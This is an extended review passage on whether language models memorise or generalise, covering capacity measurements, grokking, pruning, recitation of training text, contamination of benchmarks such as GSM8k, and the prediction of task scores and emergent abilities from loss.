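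This result is less dramatic than it sounds because the logarithm describes the width, and the parameter count derived from the width leaves out the embedding table, which grew with the number of facts in these experiments. Random facts can't be compressed, so the model must store the information somewhere, and much of it may be in the table. Still, the result shows that the familiar figures could be too low for well-tuned models.

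In a second experiment that bears more directly on rules, the same study by Basareh and colleagues added relations that work in both directions, so that one fact implies another, and relations that follow from two others in a chain. The models could then learn more facts for their size. They evidently used the regularities to save space, as expected from the compression argument.

### Grokking, or finding the rule late

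Arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because researchers can hold back some of the sums. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic tables. In some runs, a network learned its training examples but still did no better than chance on the rest. Long afterwards, its accuracy on the held-back examples rose to 100%. They called this delayed generalisation grokking, and it took longer when the network had fewer training examples.

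Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the same delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic. They attribute the delay to the overall size of a network's parameters, because many sizes fit the training data but only some also work on new data. Grokking therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. Morris and colleagues use "grokking" more loosely, for the amount of training text at which their models begin to generalise.

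If capacity determines when grokking occurs, a model with room for all the answers should memorise them before finding the rule, while a smaller one should have to find the rule straight away. Song and Ye tested this on division with numbers that wrap around at a prime p, using half of all possible problems for training. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, and the answers take up about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to store them.

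Models slightly too small to store the list of sums still got almost every sum right, including those they had not seen, so they must have found a more compact way to produce the answers. But models with more than enough room for the list also generalised at once. Only even larger models memorised first and generalised later, a pattern known as grokking.

Song and Ye attribute this to whether a model learns the rule or memorises the answers first. For each model size, they measured how long a model takes to learn the rule and how long it takes to memorise an equally large set of random answers. In one of their fits, memorising takes about 3,100 passes through the data when the answers fill half the model's capacity, but only 37 when they fill a tenth. Larger models therefore memorise much sooner, while the time they need to learn the rule shrinks less. Grokking should begin at the model size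 where memorising becomes faster than learning the rule.

Ordering the ten primes by this crossing point gave almost the same order as ranking them by the model size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, but Song and Ye saw consistent grokking in five cases with primes between 173 and 191. They saw none at 193, 197 or 199.

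A model can thus learn a rule even when it has plenty of room to store a list, not only when room is short. Training tends to adopt whichever solution it reaches first, and that can be the rule. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which learn thousands of tasks at once and go through most of their text only a few times. Song and Ye leave realistic tasks to future work.

A model can also learn a rule that doesn't show in its answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition with numbers that wrap around at 113, and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. Large enough networks memorised all the wrong answers. Error on new sums was highest in networks just large enough to do this, and fell in larger ones. This is double descent again, with model size varied instead of the amount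 of data.

Addition that wraps around is like turning the hand of a clock, so a network can represent each number as an angle and add the angles. The parameters attached to each unit of the network then follow a wave. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit and discarded the rest. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, while the discarded part mostly reproduced the wrong answers. The original network had learned to add, but the answers it had memorised overrode the rule.

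Liu and Lu knew what to look for because mathematicians can write down the solution to this task. A method that divided the network without using this knowledge recovered much less of the rule. No comparable filter exists for legal reasoning, for example. Still, the experiment weakens the common inference that a model which gives memorised answers has learned nothing more general.

### What a smaller model loses first

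If facts take up space in proportion to their number and skills do not, shrinking a language model should damage its knowledge first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* by pruning, or setting some of a trained model's parameters to zero. They pruned four models from Meta's OPT and LLaMA series, with 13 to 33 billion parameters each, and measured how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

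| Task | Parameters removed before accuracy fell by 5% |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, from memory | 30% |
| Questions from a knowledge database, from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a passage containing the answer | 50% |
| Questions typed into Google, with a passage containing the answer | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that gives a made-up answer | 70% |
| Learning a new classification rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

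A model can't have stored the made-up answers, so it has to use the passage. One pruned model did 9.7% better on this task than the original, possibly because fewer stored facts interfered with its use of the passage. In the classification task, each example was a list of four whole numbers with a label, and the model had to label a new list. The rule was new each time, so knowledge of the world helped little.

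Pruning might damage facts for reasons unrelated to model size, so Jin and colleagues also compared separately trained OPT models of different sizes. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced accuracy by more than 5% on questions answered from memory. When the models had a passage to read, going from 30 to 6.7 billion did not reduce accuracy by that much. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the space needed for facts grows with the number of facts, while a small, reusable set of parameters is enough to learn from examples in the prompt.

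These experiments show that some abilities depend on model size more than others, but they don't show that every skill needs few parameters. Copying an answer out of a passage is easy, and the classification rules were simple. Jin and colleagues made the classification harder by using longer lists, and heavily pruned models could still do it, but even the harder version is much simpler than writing a proof.

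*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* also describes an experiment that removed selected directions from OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The high-curvature directions associated with memorised passages differ from one passage to the next, so they look flat when averaged over many passages. Directions that many passages share stay moderately curved. With the flat directions removed, the model recited much less of its training text and got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. Its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied passage held up, and some reasoning scores rose.

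The damage to arithmetic is hard to explain with a simple division into facts and skills. The researchers suggest that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised parts of the model, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. A procedure that needs exact digits may be easier to break than one that doesn't.

### More parameters for facts, more text for code

Hoffmann and colleagues found a single best way to divide compute between model size and data. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best division is the same for every ability. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they found the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers, once for knowledge questions and once for programming tasks, which they used as a stand-in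 for reasoning.

Compared with the model that Meta's scaling law recommends for general text, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less text, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. This pattern was first hypothesized from one group of tests and then confirmed on another. We should expect it if each new fact takes up space in the model, while a programming pattern takes many examples to learn but little space to store.

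The training text might also explain the difference. It was 58% fact-rich text and only 20% code, so the models may simply have needed more code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of knowledge text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to about 84%. Adding code raised the best model size for code, but at equal shares, knowledge questions still needed more parameters. They could run this check only at the smallest budget, so it is uncertain whether the whole difference persists in larger models.

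Coding also depends on stored facts, since a programmer has to remember the names of functions as well as reason about them. Tests that covered many programming languages favoured larger models than tests in Python alone did. Roberts and colleagues suggest that small models are trained on too little of the rarer languages to compress them well, though they could not test this rigorously.

When Roberts and colleagues changed the mixture in the same experiments, the loss on general web pages rose and fell with the loss on knowledge questions, while the loss on a collection of code followed the programming tests. None of their test texts represented both abilities. The choice of test text changed the best model size by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. A scaling law fitted to web text may therefore mostly describe how models acquire knowledge,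 and predict progress in programming less well.

### Keeping part of the text outside the model

If facts use up parameters, a developer could store some facts outside the model and let it look them up. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided one collection of web text between training and a searchable store. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. For each test question, a search program added the five most relevant passages from the store to the prompt.

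With one stored token per parameter, the median improvement was already 91% of the largest measured, and making the store up to 20 times larger added little.

They also filled the store with text the model had already trained on. For models with 728 million parameters or more, this still gave 72% to 92% of the improvement from new text. If these models had kept usable copies of their training passages, seeing them again should have helped much less. Based on the capacity figures, a model with 3 billion parameters can't hold 100 billion tokens, which may explain why they hadn't kept such copies. Some of the benefit may come from the search itself, because the program that chose the passages used an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any of the models tested.

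On most of the tests, smaller models with less training gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer, but larger models with more training generally gained more in accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. A passage can raise the probability of the right answer and still leave it below that of a wrong one, and choosing between them seems to require something the passage doesn't supply. When Singh and colleagues improved the search queries, results got better on tests that rely heavily on knowledge and hardly changed on the others.

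## Tests of trained models: tracing answers to the training text and altering the questions

Outside controlled experiments, nobody knows exactly what a model could have stored. But researchers can search the training text for the passages an answer depends on, and they can change a question so that a stored answer is no longer correct.

### Reciting the training text

Recitation is the most literal kind of storage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured it in EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. They gave a model a passage from the Pile without its last 50 tokens (about 25 words) and had it continue with the most likely token at every step. They counted the passage as memorised if all 50 tokens matched the original. Most passages occur only a few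 times in the Pile, so they chose a sample of about 500,000 that gave much more weight to heavily repeated ones.

On this sample, each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of recited passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at guessing how a passage continues, which could have produced the same trend. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-Neo must therefore have memorized most of what it recited.

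Recitation also increased with the number of copies in the training text and with the length of the prompt. The largest model recited 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These percentages are high because the sample favours repeated text. The largest model recited 7% of 1,000-token passages drawn at random, while the smallest recited 4% and GPT-2 recited 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model can recite at least 1% of the Pile, or roughly 3 billion tokens. That amount would fit within the capacity that later experiments imply for a model of that size.

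How much a model recites depends heavily on its training text. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. Larger OPT models recited more than smaller ones, but even the 66-billion-parameter model recited less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. The comparison is inexact because some of the test passages may not have been in OPT's training text. If the low figure for OPT is roughly right, most of the larger OPT models' advantage over the small ones must come from something other than recitation.

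Checking only for the expected ending also misses some memorized text. For passages repeated 100 times in the training text, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected ending, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training text.

### When memorisation happens

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that EleutherAI's Pythia models, whose snapshots from throughout training are public, did not learn the general patterns of language first and store individual passages only after the easier gains had run out. They followed 64 passages that the finished model reproduces word for word and 64 that it doesn't. Half of the reproduced passages have more than five copies in the training text, and the other half have five or fewer.

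In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on the memorised passages diverged from the loss on the other passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its score on a standard grammar test first levelled off at about the same step, so memorisation began alongside basic grammar or before it.

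The sample is small, and part of the early gap may exist only because memorised passages are easier to predict. But other evidence suggests that early memorisation can be useful. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes experiments in which frequently repeated examples sped up a model's learning of mechanisms it later needed for other examples.

Eichin and colleagues also suggest why some passages need many copies to be memorised. They calculated how updates to the parameters would change the loss on each passage. Updates from other text tended to undo what the model had stored of the often-repeated passages, so the model had to be trained on them again. These updates made little difference, on average, to the rare passages it had memorised.

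Memorisation also seems to depend on what a model has already learned. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a base model further on a smaller collection of text. They measured how unlikely each passage was under the base model and how much a single training step lowered the model's loss on that passage. A classifier could usually predict from such measurements which passages the model would reproduce after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of memorised passages grew with model size as a power law, with exponents from 0.39 to 0.83. Doubling the size therefore raised the share by 31% to 78%.

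When Borkar and colleagues removed the passages that the classifier ranked as most likely to be memorised, the fine-tuned model reproduced much less memorised text and was almost as useful. Like the experiments with weight decay, this result suggests that verbatim storage contributes little to what a model gains from its training text.

### Facts need many documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted relevant training documents instead of exact copies, because a model can recall a fact without reciting any passage. For each trivia question, they identified the main person, place or thing in the question and in the answer, and counted the documents that mention both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention Dante and Florence. The count is rough, as only 33% of the 300 such documents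 they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, though another 27% contained something relevant.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training text contained around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who were given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. A retraining experiment gave more direct evidence that accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of the training text) and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that had lost many documents, it did much worse than a model trained on all the text. Both models did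 badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

For this kind of knowledge, the returns to data are poor. BLOOM's accuracy was only about ten percentage points higher where there were ten times as many relevant documents. Adding a different source of text might not help much either, because across five large text collections, the facts common in one tended to be common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better on rare facts, but their accuracy rose only in proportion to the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, a model would need 10^15 or 10^18 parameters (the paper gives both figures) to match human accuracy, at least 5,000 times as many as BLOOM has.

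Kandpal and colleagues also gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. The models then answered questions about rare facts at least as accurately as questions about common ones, so they had lacked the information rather than the ability to use it.

A model has to store facts on either reading of falling loss, so evidence about factual questions can't show which reading is right. That requires the same kind of evidence for questions that a model could answer by applying a method.

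### Which documents an answer depends on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, collected this evidence by tracing answers to individual documents. Measuring a document's influence exactly would require retraining the model without it and seeing how much less likely the answer becomes. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining. Roughly, a document scores highly if adjusting the parameters to make it more likely would also make the answer more likely. When they checked the method on a fine-tuned model, removing the highest-scoring documents from the fine-tuning text and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

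The study used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked the same 5 million training documents for each question. Each model was given 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
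|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure in the first row.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the ranked documents included intermediate steps such as 7 − 4 = 3, so a lack of worked sums in the training text doesn't fully explain the difference. The documents containing these steps had little influence. The influential documents more often showed a method, such as a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line or an exam question about the slope formula.

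Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. There was mostly no such overlap between factual questions, and little between control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. However, some of the overlap between slope questions seemed to come from the way the steps were laid out.

The main weakness is that the 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text. Ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining the model. If the models were retrieving answers from rare documents outside the sample, the results could be much the same. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, because the answers that were in the sample had so little influence. They also chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of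 the time, so the results may not apply to problems that a model can only sometimes solve.

The study is good evidence that a model can generalise in a modest way, by learning a method from documents and applying it to new numbers, which a store of answers could not do. It does not settle whether a model can work out a method that no document describes.

### New and altered school problems

Tracing answers requires the training text, which most developers keep secret, while altering questions requires only access to the model. Much of this work started from GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved over 95% of its test problems, but the problems and solutions had been online for years and could easily have entered the training text.

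Zhang, Da and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) with a new set, GSM1k. It contains 1,205 similar problems, written by people without help from any language model and matched to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, when chance would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, so the new set was no harder.

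The models whose scores fell most did 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Nearly all the models in Microsoft's Phi series and the Mistral series scored lower on them, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved over half of them.

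Leaked test problems probably explain part of these drops. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops. But the Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their training text included a few of the test problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training text that resembled the test, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it.

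In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made longer versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant clause added. These are the scores, in per cent, of seven of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
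|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in a question is the most direct test for stored answers, because it changes the answer but not the method. A model that had only stored the answers would have scored close to zero on the altered questions, but the largest drop in the table is 8 points, and GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

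Even the small drops are uncertain. With only 100 original problems, chance can easily move a score of 87% by three or four points. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that some other researchers consider more appropriate. The new versions also had slightly larger numbers.

The longer versions are harder problems, so lower scores on them don't show that a model was retrieving anything. The tests that add irrelevant clauses are more revealing. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five from the total. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause usually didn't help.

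Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models are imitating reasoning steps from their training text and can't reason logically. The kiwi error does look like imitation, since almost every number in an ordinary school problem is there to be used. But the models had no stored answer to give here. They applied a habit that works on most problems to one where it fails, which is poor generalisation and not retrieval. (Some of the clauses might also confuse people. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them.)

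All these models are now old. OpenAI had trained the newest one in the table, o1-preview, to reason at length before answering, and it did by far the best on the problems with an irrelevant clause. Its result is a reason not to treat the 2024 failures as a fixed limit of language models.

### Recent models on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. The set has 136 original questions, each with three variants that change details such as the names, the order of clauses or the image. The researchers kept an original question only if at least three out of four people solved it and at least one of several earlier models failed on it.

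The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each. Their estimate averaged 86% for the same five models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
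| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this gap arises because a single error in 16 tries counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random across its tries, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. If it always failed on the same 2% of questions, the figure would be about 91%, close to the 92.4% that Kelly and colleagues measured. So its answers are very consistent, and it reliably gets a small number of questions wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try.

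The gap does not measure memorisation, because the original questions were new when the researchers wrote them and models had no stored answers to them. The originals were also about as hard as the variants. When a model failed on any of the four versions, it usually failed on only one. Different models often failed on the same version, which suggests that it was harder in some way.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. On questions without images, the nine best models each got 83% to 97% right on all 16 tries.

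One kind of error looks like retrieval. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. That figure is approximate because another language model sorted the errors. Such errors occurred in less than 1% of all tries, but the rate on altered riddles must be higher, because most of the questions had no famous answer to fall back on. Models of late 2026 sometimes make the mistake that Bender and Koller's argument predicts, but it accounts for a small part of their failures, even on questions chosen to make models fail.

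With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 tries fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following text questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images. Looking up a stored answer should not take much reasoning, so the large drop on the text questions suggests that the model works out those answers step by step and makes more mistakes when it reasons less.

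### Problems that nobody had solved

Altered questions cannot fully rule out retrieval, because the training text may contain a similar question. Open problems in mathematics mostly rule it out. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also mention a reported formalisation that year, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer can check both results step by step.

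No training text contained the new arguments, so the models cannot have retrieved them and must be able to do more than rephrase what people had already written. The computer check also answers Chiang's worry that readers mistake new wording for comprehension, because a proof checker rejects a step that merely sounds right.

Finding a new proof is generalisation in the terms used here, and it goes well beyond putting new numbers into a known formula. A sceptic could reply that the proof consists largely of known lemmas and techniques, each of which a model could have recalled. That is probably true, as it is of most proofs by people, but no document contains the combination that works, so the model has to find it.

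The proofs are weaker evidence of reliability. A system with a proof checker can make many attempts and keep the one that passes, so a finished proof shows that the system can find an argument but not how often it does. Models of the same generation can still miscount coffee mugs in a photograph.

It is also hard to tell from these results how much of this ability comes from pretraining data. The systems have had reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can grade, which can improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss, and they reason at length before they answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores show how much reasoning time can matter even on easy questions. To isolate the effect of the data, a developer would have to train base models on different amounts of text, give them all the same post-training and reasoning time, and compare which problems they solve.

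## Predicting task scores from loss

A scaling law predicts the loss of a larger model, but a forecaster usually wants to know what that model will be able to do. Researchers therefore first use the scaling law to predict loss from model size and training data, then convert that loss into a test score with a second curve, fitted to models they have already trained and tested. Most of the uncertainty is in the second step. This step is also relevant to what models learn, because if lower loss meant better understanding, two models with the same loss should do about equally well on the same tests.

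### The second curve

The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing and a + b is the highest score a model can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises around that point. L can be the average loss on ordinary text or the loss on only the right answers to the test questions.

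The flat end of the curve makes forecasting difficult. Suppose a test has four options per question, and three small models have losses of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. The table compares two invented curves that both run from 25% to 100%. Curve A has L₀ = 0.9 and k = 15, and curve B has L₀ = 0.8 and k = 12.

| Loss | Score on curve A | Score on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| 1.3 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
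| 1.2 | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 42.4% |
| 0.7 | 96.4% | 82.6% |

With 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 25% by more than a point, so a forecaster can't tell from the three small models which curve is right. Yet the two curves' forecasts for a model with a loss of 0.9 differ by 20 points. To choose between them, the forecaster needs a model whose score has begun to rise, and such a model may cost far more to train than the small ones.

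### Two forecasts from 2024

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They predicted the loss of their largest models to within 0.7% from runs that used 300 times less compute.

For test scores they used a simpler curve than the sigmoid, in which the share of wrong answers is ε − k·e^(−γL), with ε, k and γ fitted to results from six models. They then forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Training it took about 20 times as much compute as training the six together. The table gives each forecast's error as a percentage of the model's actual error rate. If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, for example, a forecast error of 25% is ten percentage points.

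| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (what happens next) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The average is much easier to predict than the score on any single task, probably because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out. But the 0.05% error was partly luck, since it rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six models out of the fit. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters already beat guessing by ten points. The forecast therefore covered tasks that small models had started to learn, while forecasters are often more interested in tasks that small models haven't started to learn.

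Meta extrapolated much further for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, so the final model took 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of them. Meta's researchers fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the right answers in ARC Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, and then a sigmoid relating this loss to accuracy. The predicted accuracy was slightly too low, though the report doesn't include the size of the error.

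The second fit also included Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs and so could add points higher up the curve. A developer without older large models would have had a harder task. Success on one benchmark, ARC Challenge, also doesn't show how often the method works.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of cases in which the method seemed bound to fail. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57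 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

A flat score can be misleading because it may still rise in larger models. In the Word in Context test, the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

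Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
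|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors in a typical ten-token answer but raises the exact-match score by only 11 points. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error but raises the score by 55 points. A researcher who measured only exact matches would therefore see almost no improvement at first, then a sharp rise. Gadre and colleagues point out that this calculation is a special case of their curve, with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer.

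The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models. Accuracy on longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens needed to be changed to correct each answer, the same models' scores improved smoothly with size.

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so errors don't multiply this way, but scoring still involves a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a test result as how often an underlying score exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose a model's underlying scores on different questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a question counts as right when the score is above 3. If larger models raise the average from 0 to 5 in steps of 1, the share of right answers rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%.

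Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. On six tasks with sudden gains, they found that loss on the right answers fell as models grew, even among models that scored no better than chance. They added that this doesn't explain why scores rise suddenly or predict the model size at which they will.

Loss can also fall smoothly without the model getting better at the task. A model's loss on the answer to an addition problem falls when it learns that the answer is a number, and falls again when it learns roughly how many digits to expect, but neither helps it add. Even getting nine digits out of ten right is partial success at addition only if the model was adding. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that a metric has to reflect mastery of the task as well as have a suitable mathematical form.

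### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared task scores with loss instead of model size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models on between 33 and 500 billion tokens each. Models of different sizes had practically the same scores at the same loss, so a small model trained for longer could match a large one trained briefly.

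On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss dropped to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and the GSM8k school word problems in English and in Chinese translation.

To test whether the scoring had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability the model gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better, improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly, and averages 1.5 if it picks an option at random with full confidence.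 A model can improve from 1.5 towards 0.75 just by becoming less sure of its guesses.

So a change of metric doesn't remove every threshold. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice exams doesn't easily explain this one either, because scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU and C-Eval are harder. But they did not repeat the check on the word problems, where the answers are several tokens long and Schaeffer's objection is strongest. The value of 2.2 depends on their training text and vocabulary, so it can't be used as a threshold for other models.

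*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have observed sharp changes in a model's internal representations during a single training run, as well as the abrupt drops in loss on individual tokens. A smoother metric helps forecasters only if it starts to change before the score does, and on MMLU the probability of the right answer did not.

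### How often the fit holds

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines how scores changed with loss on all 46 tasks on Gadre's list. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, changed direction, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

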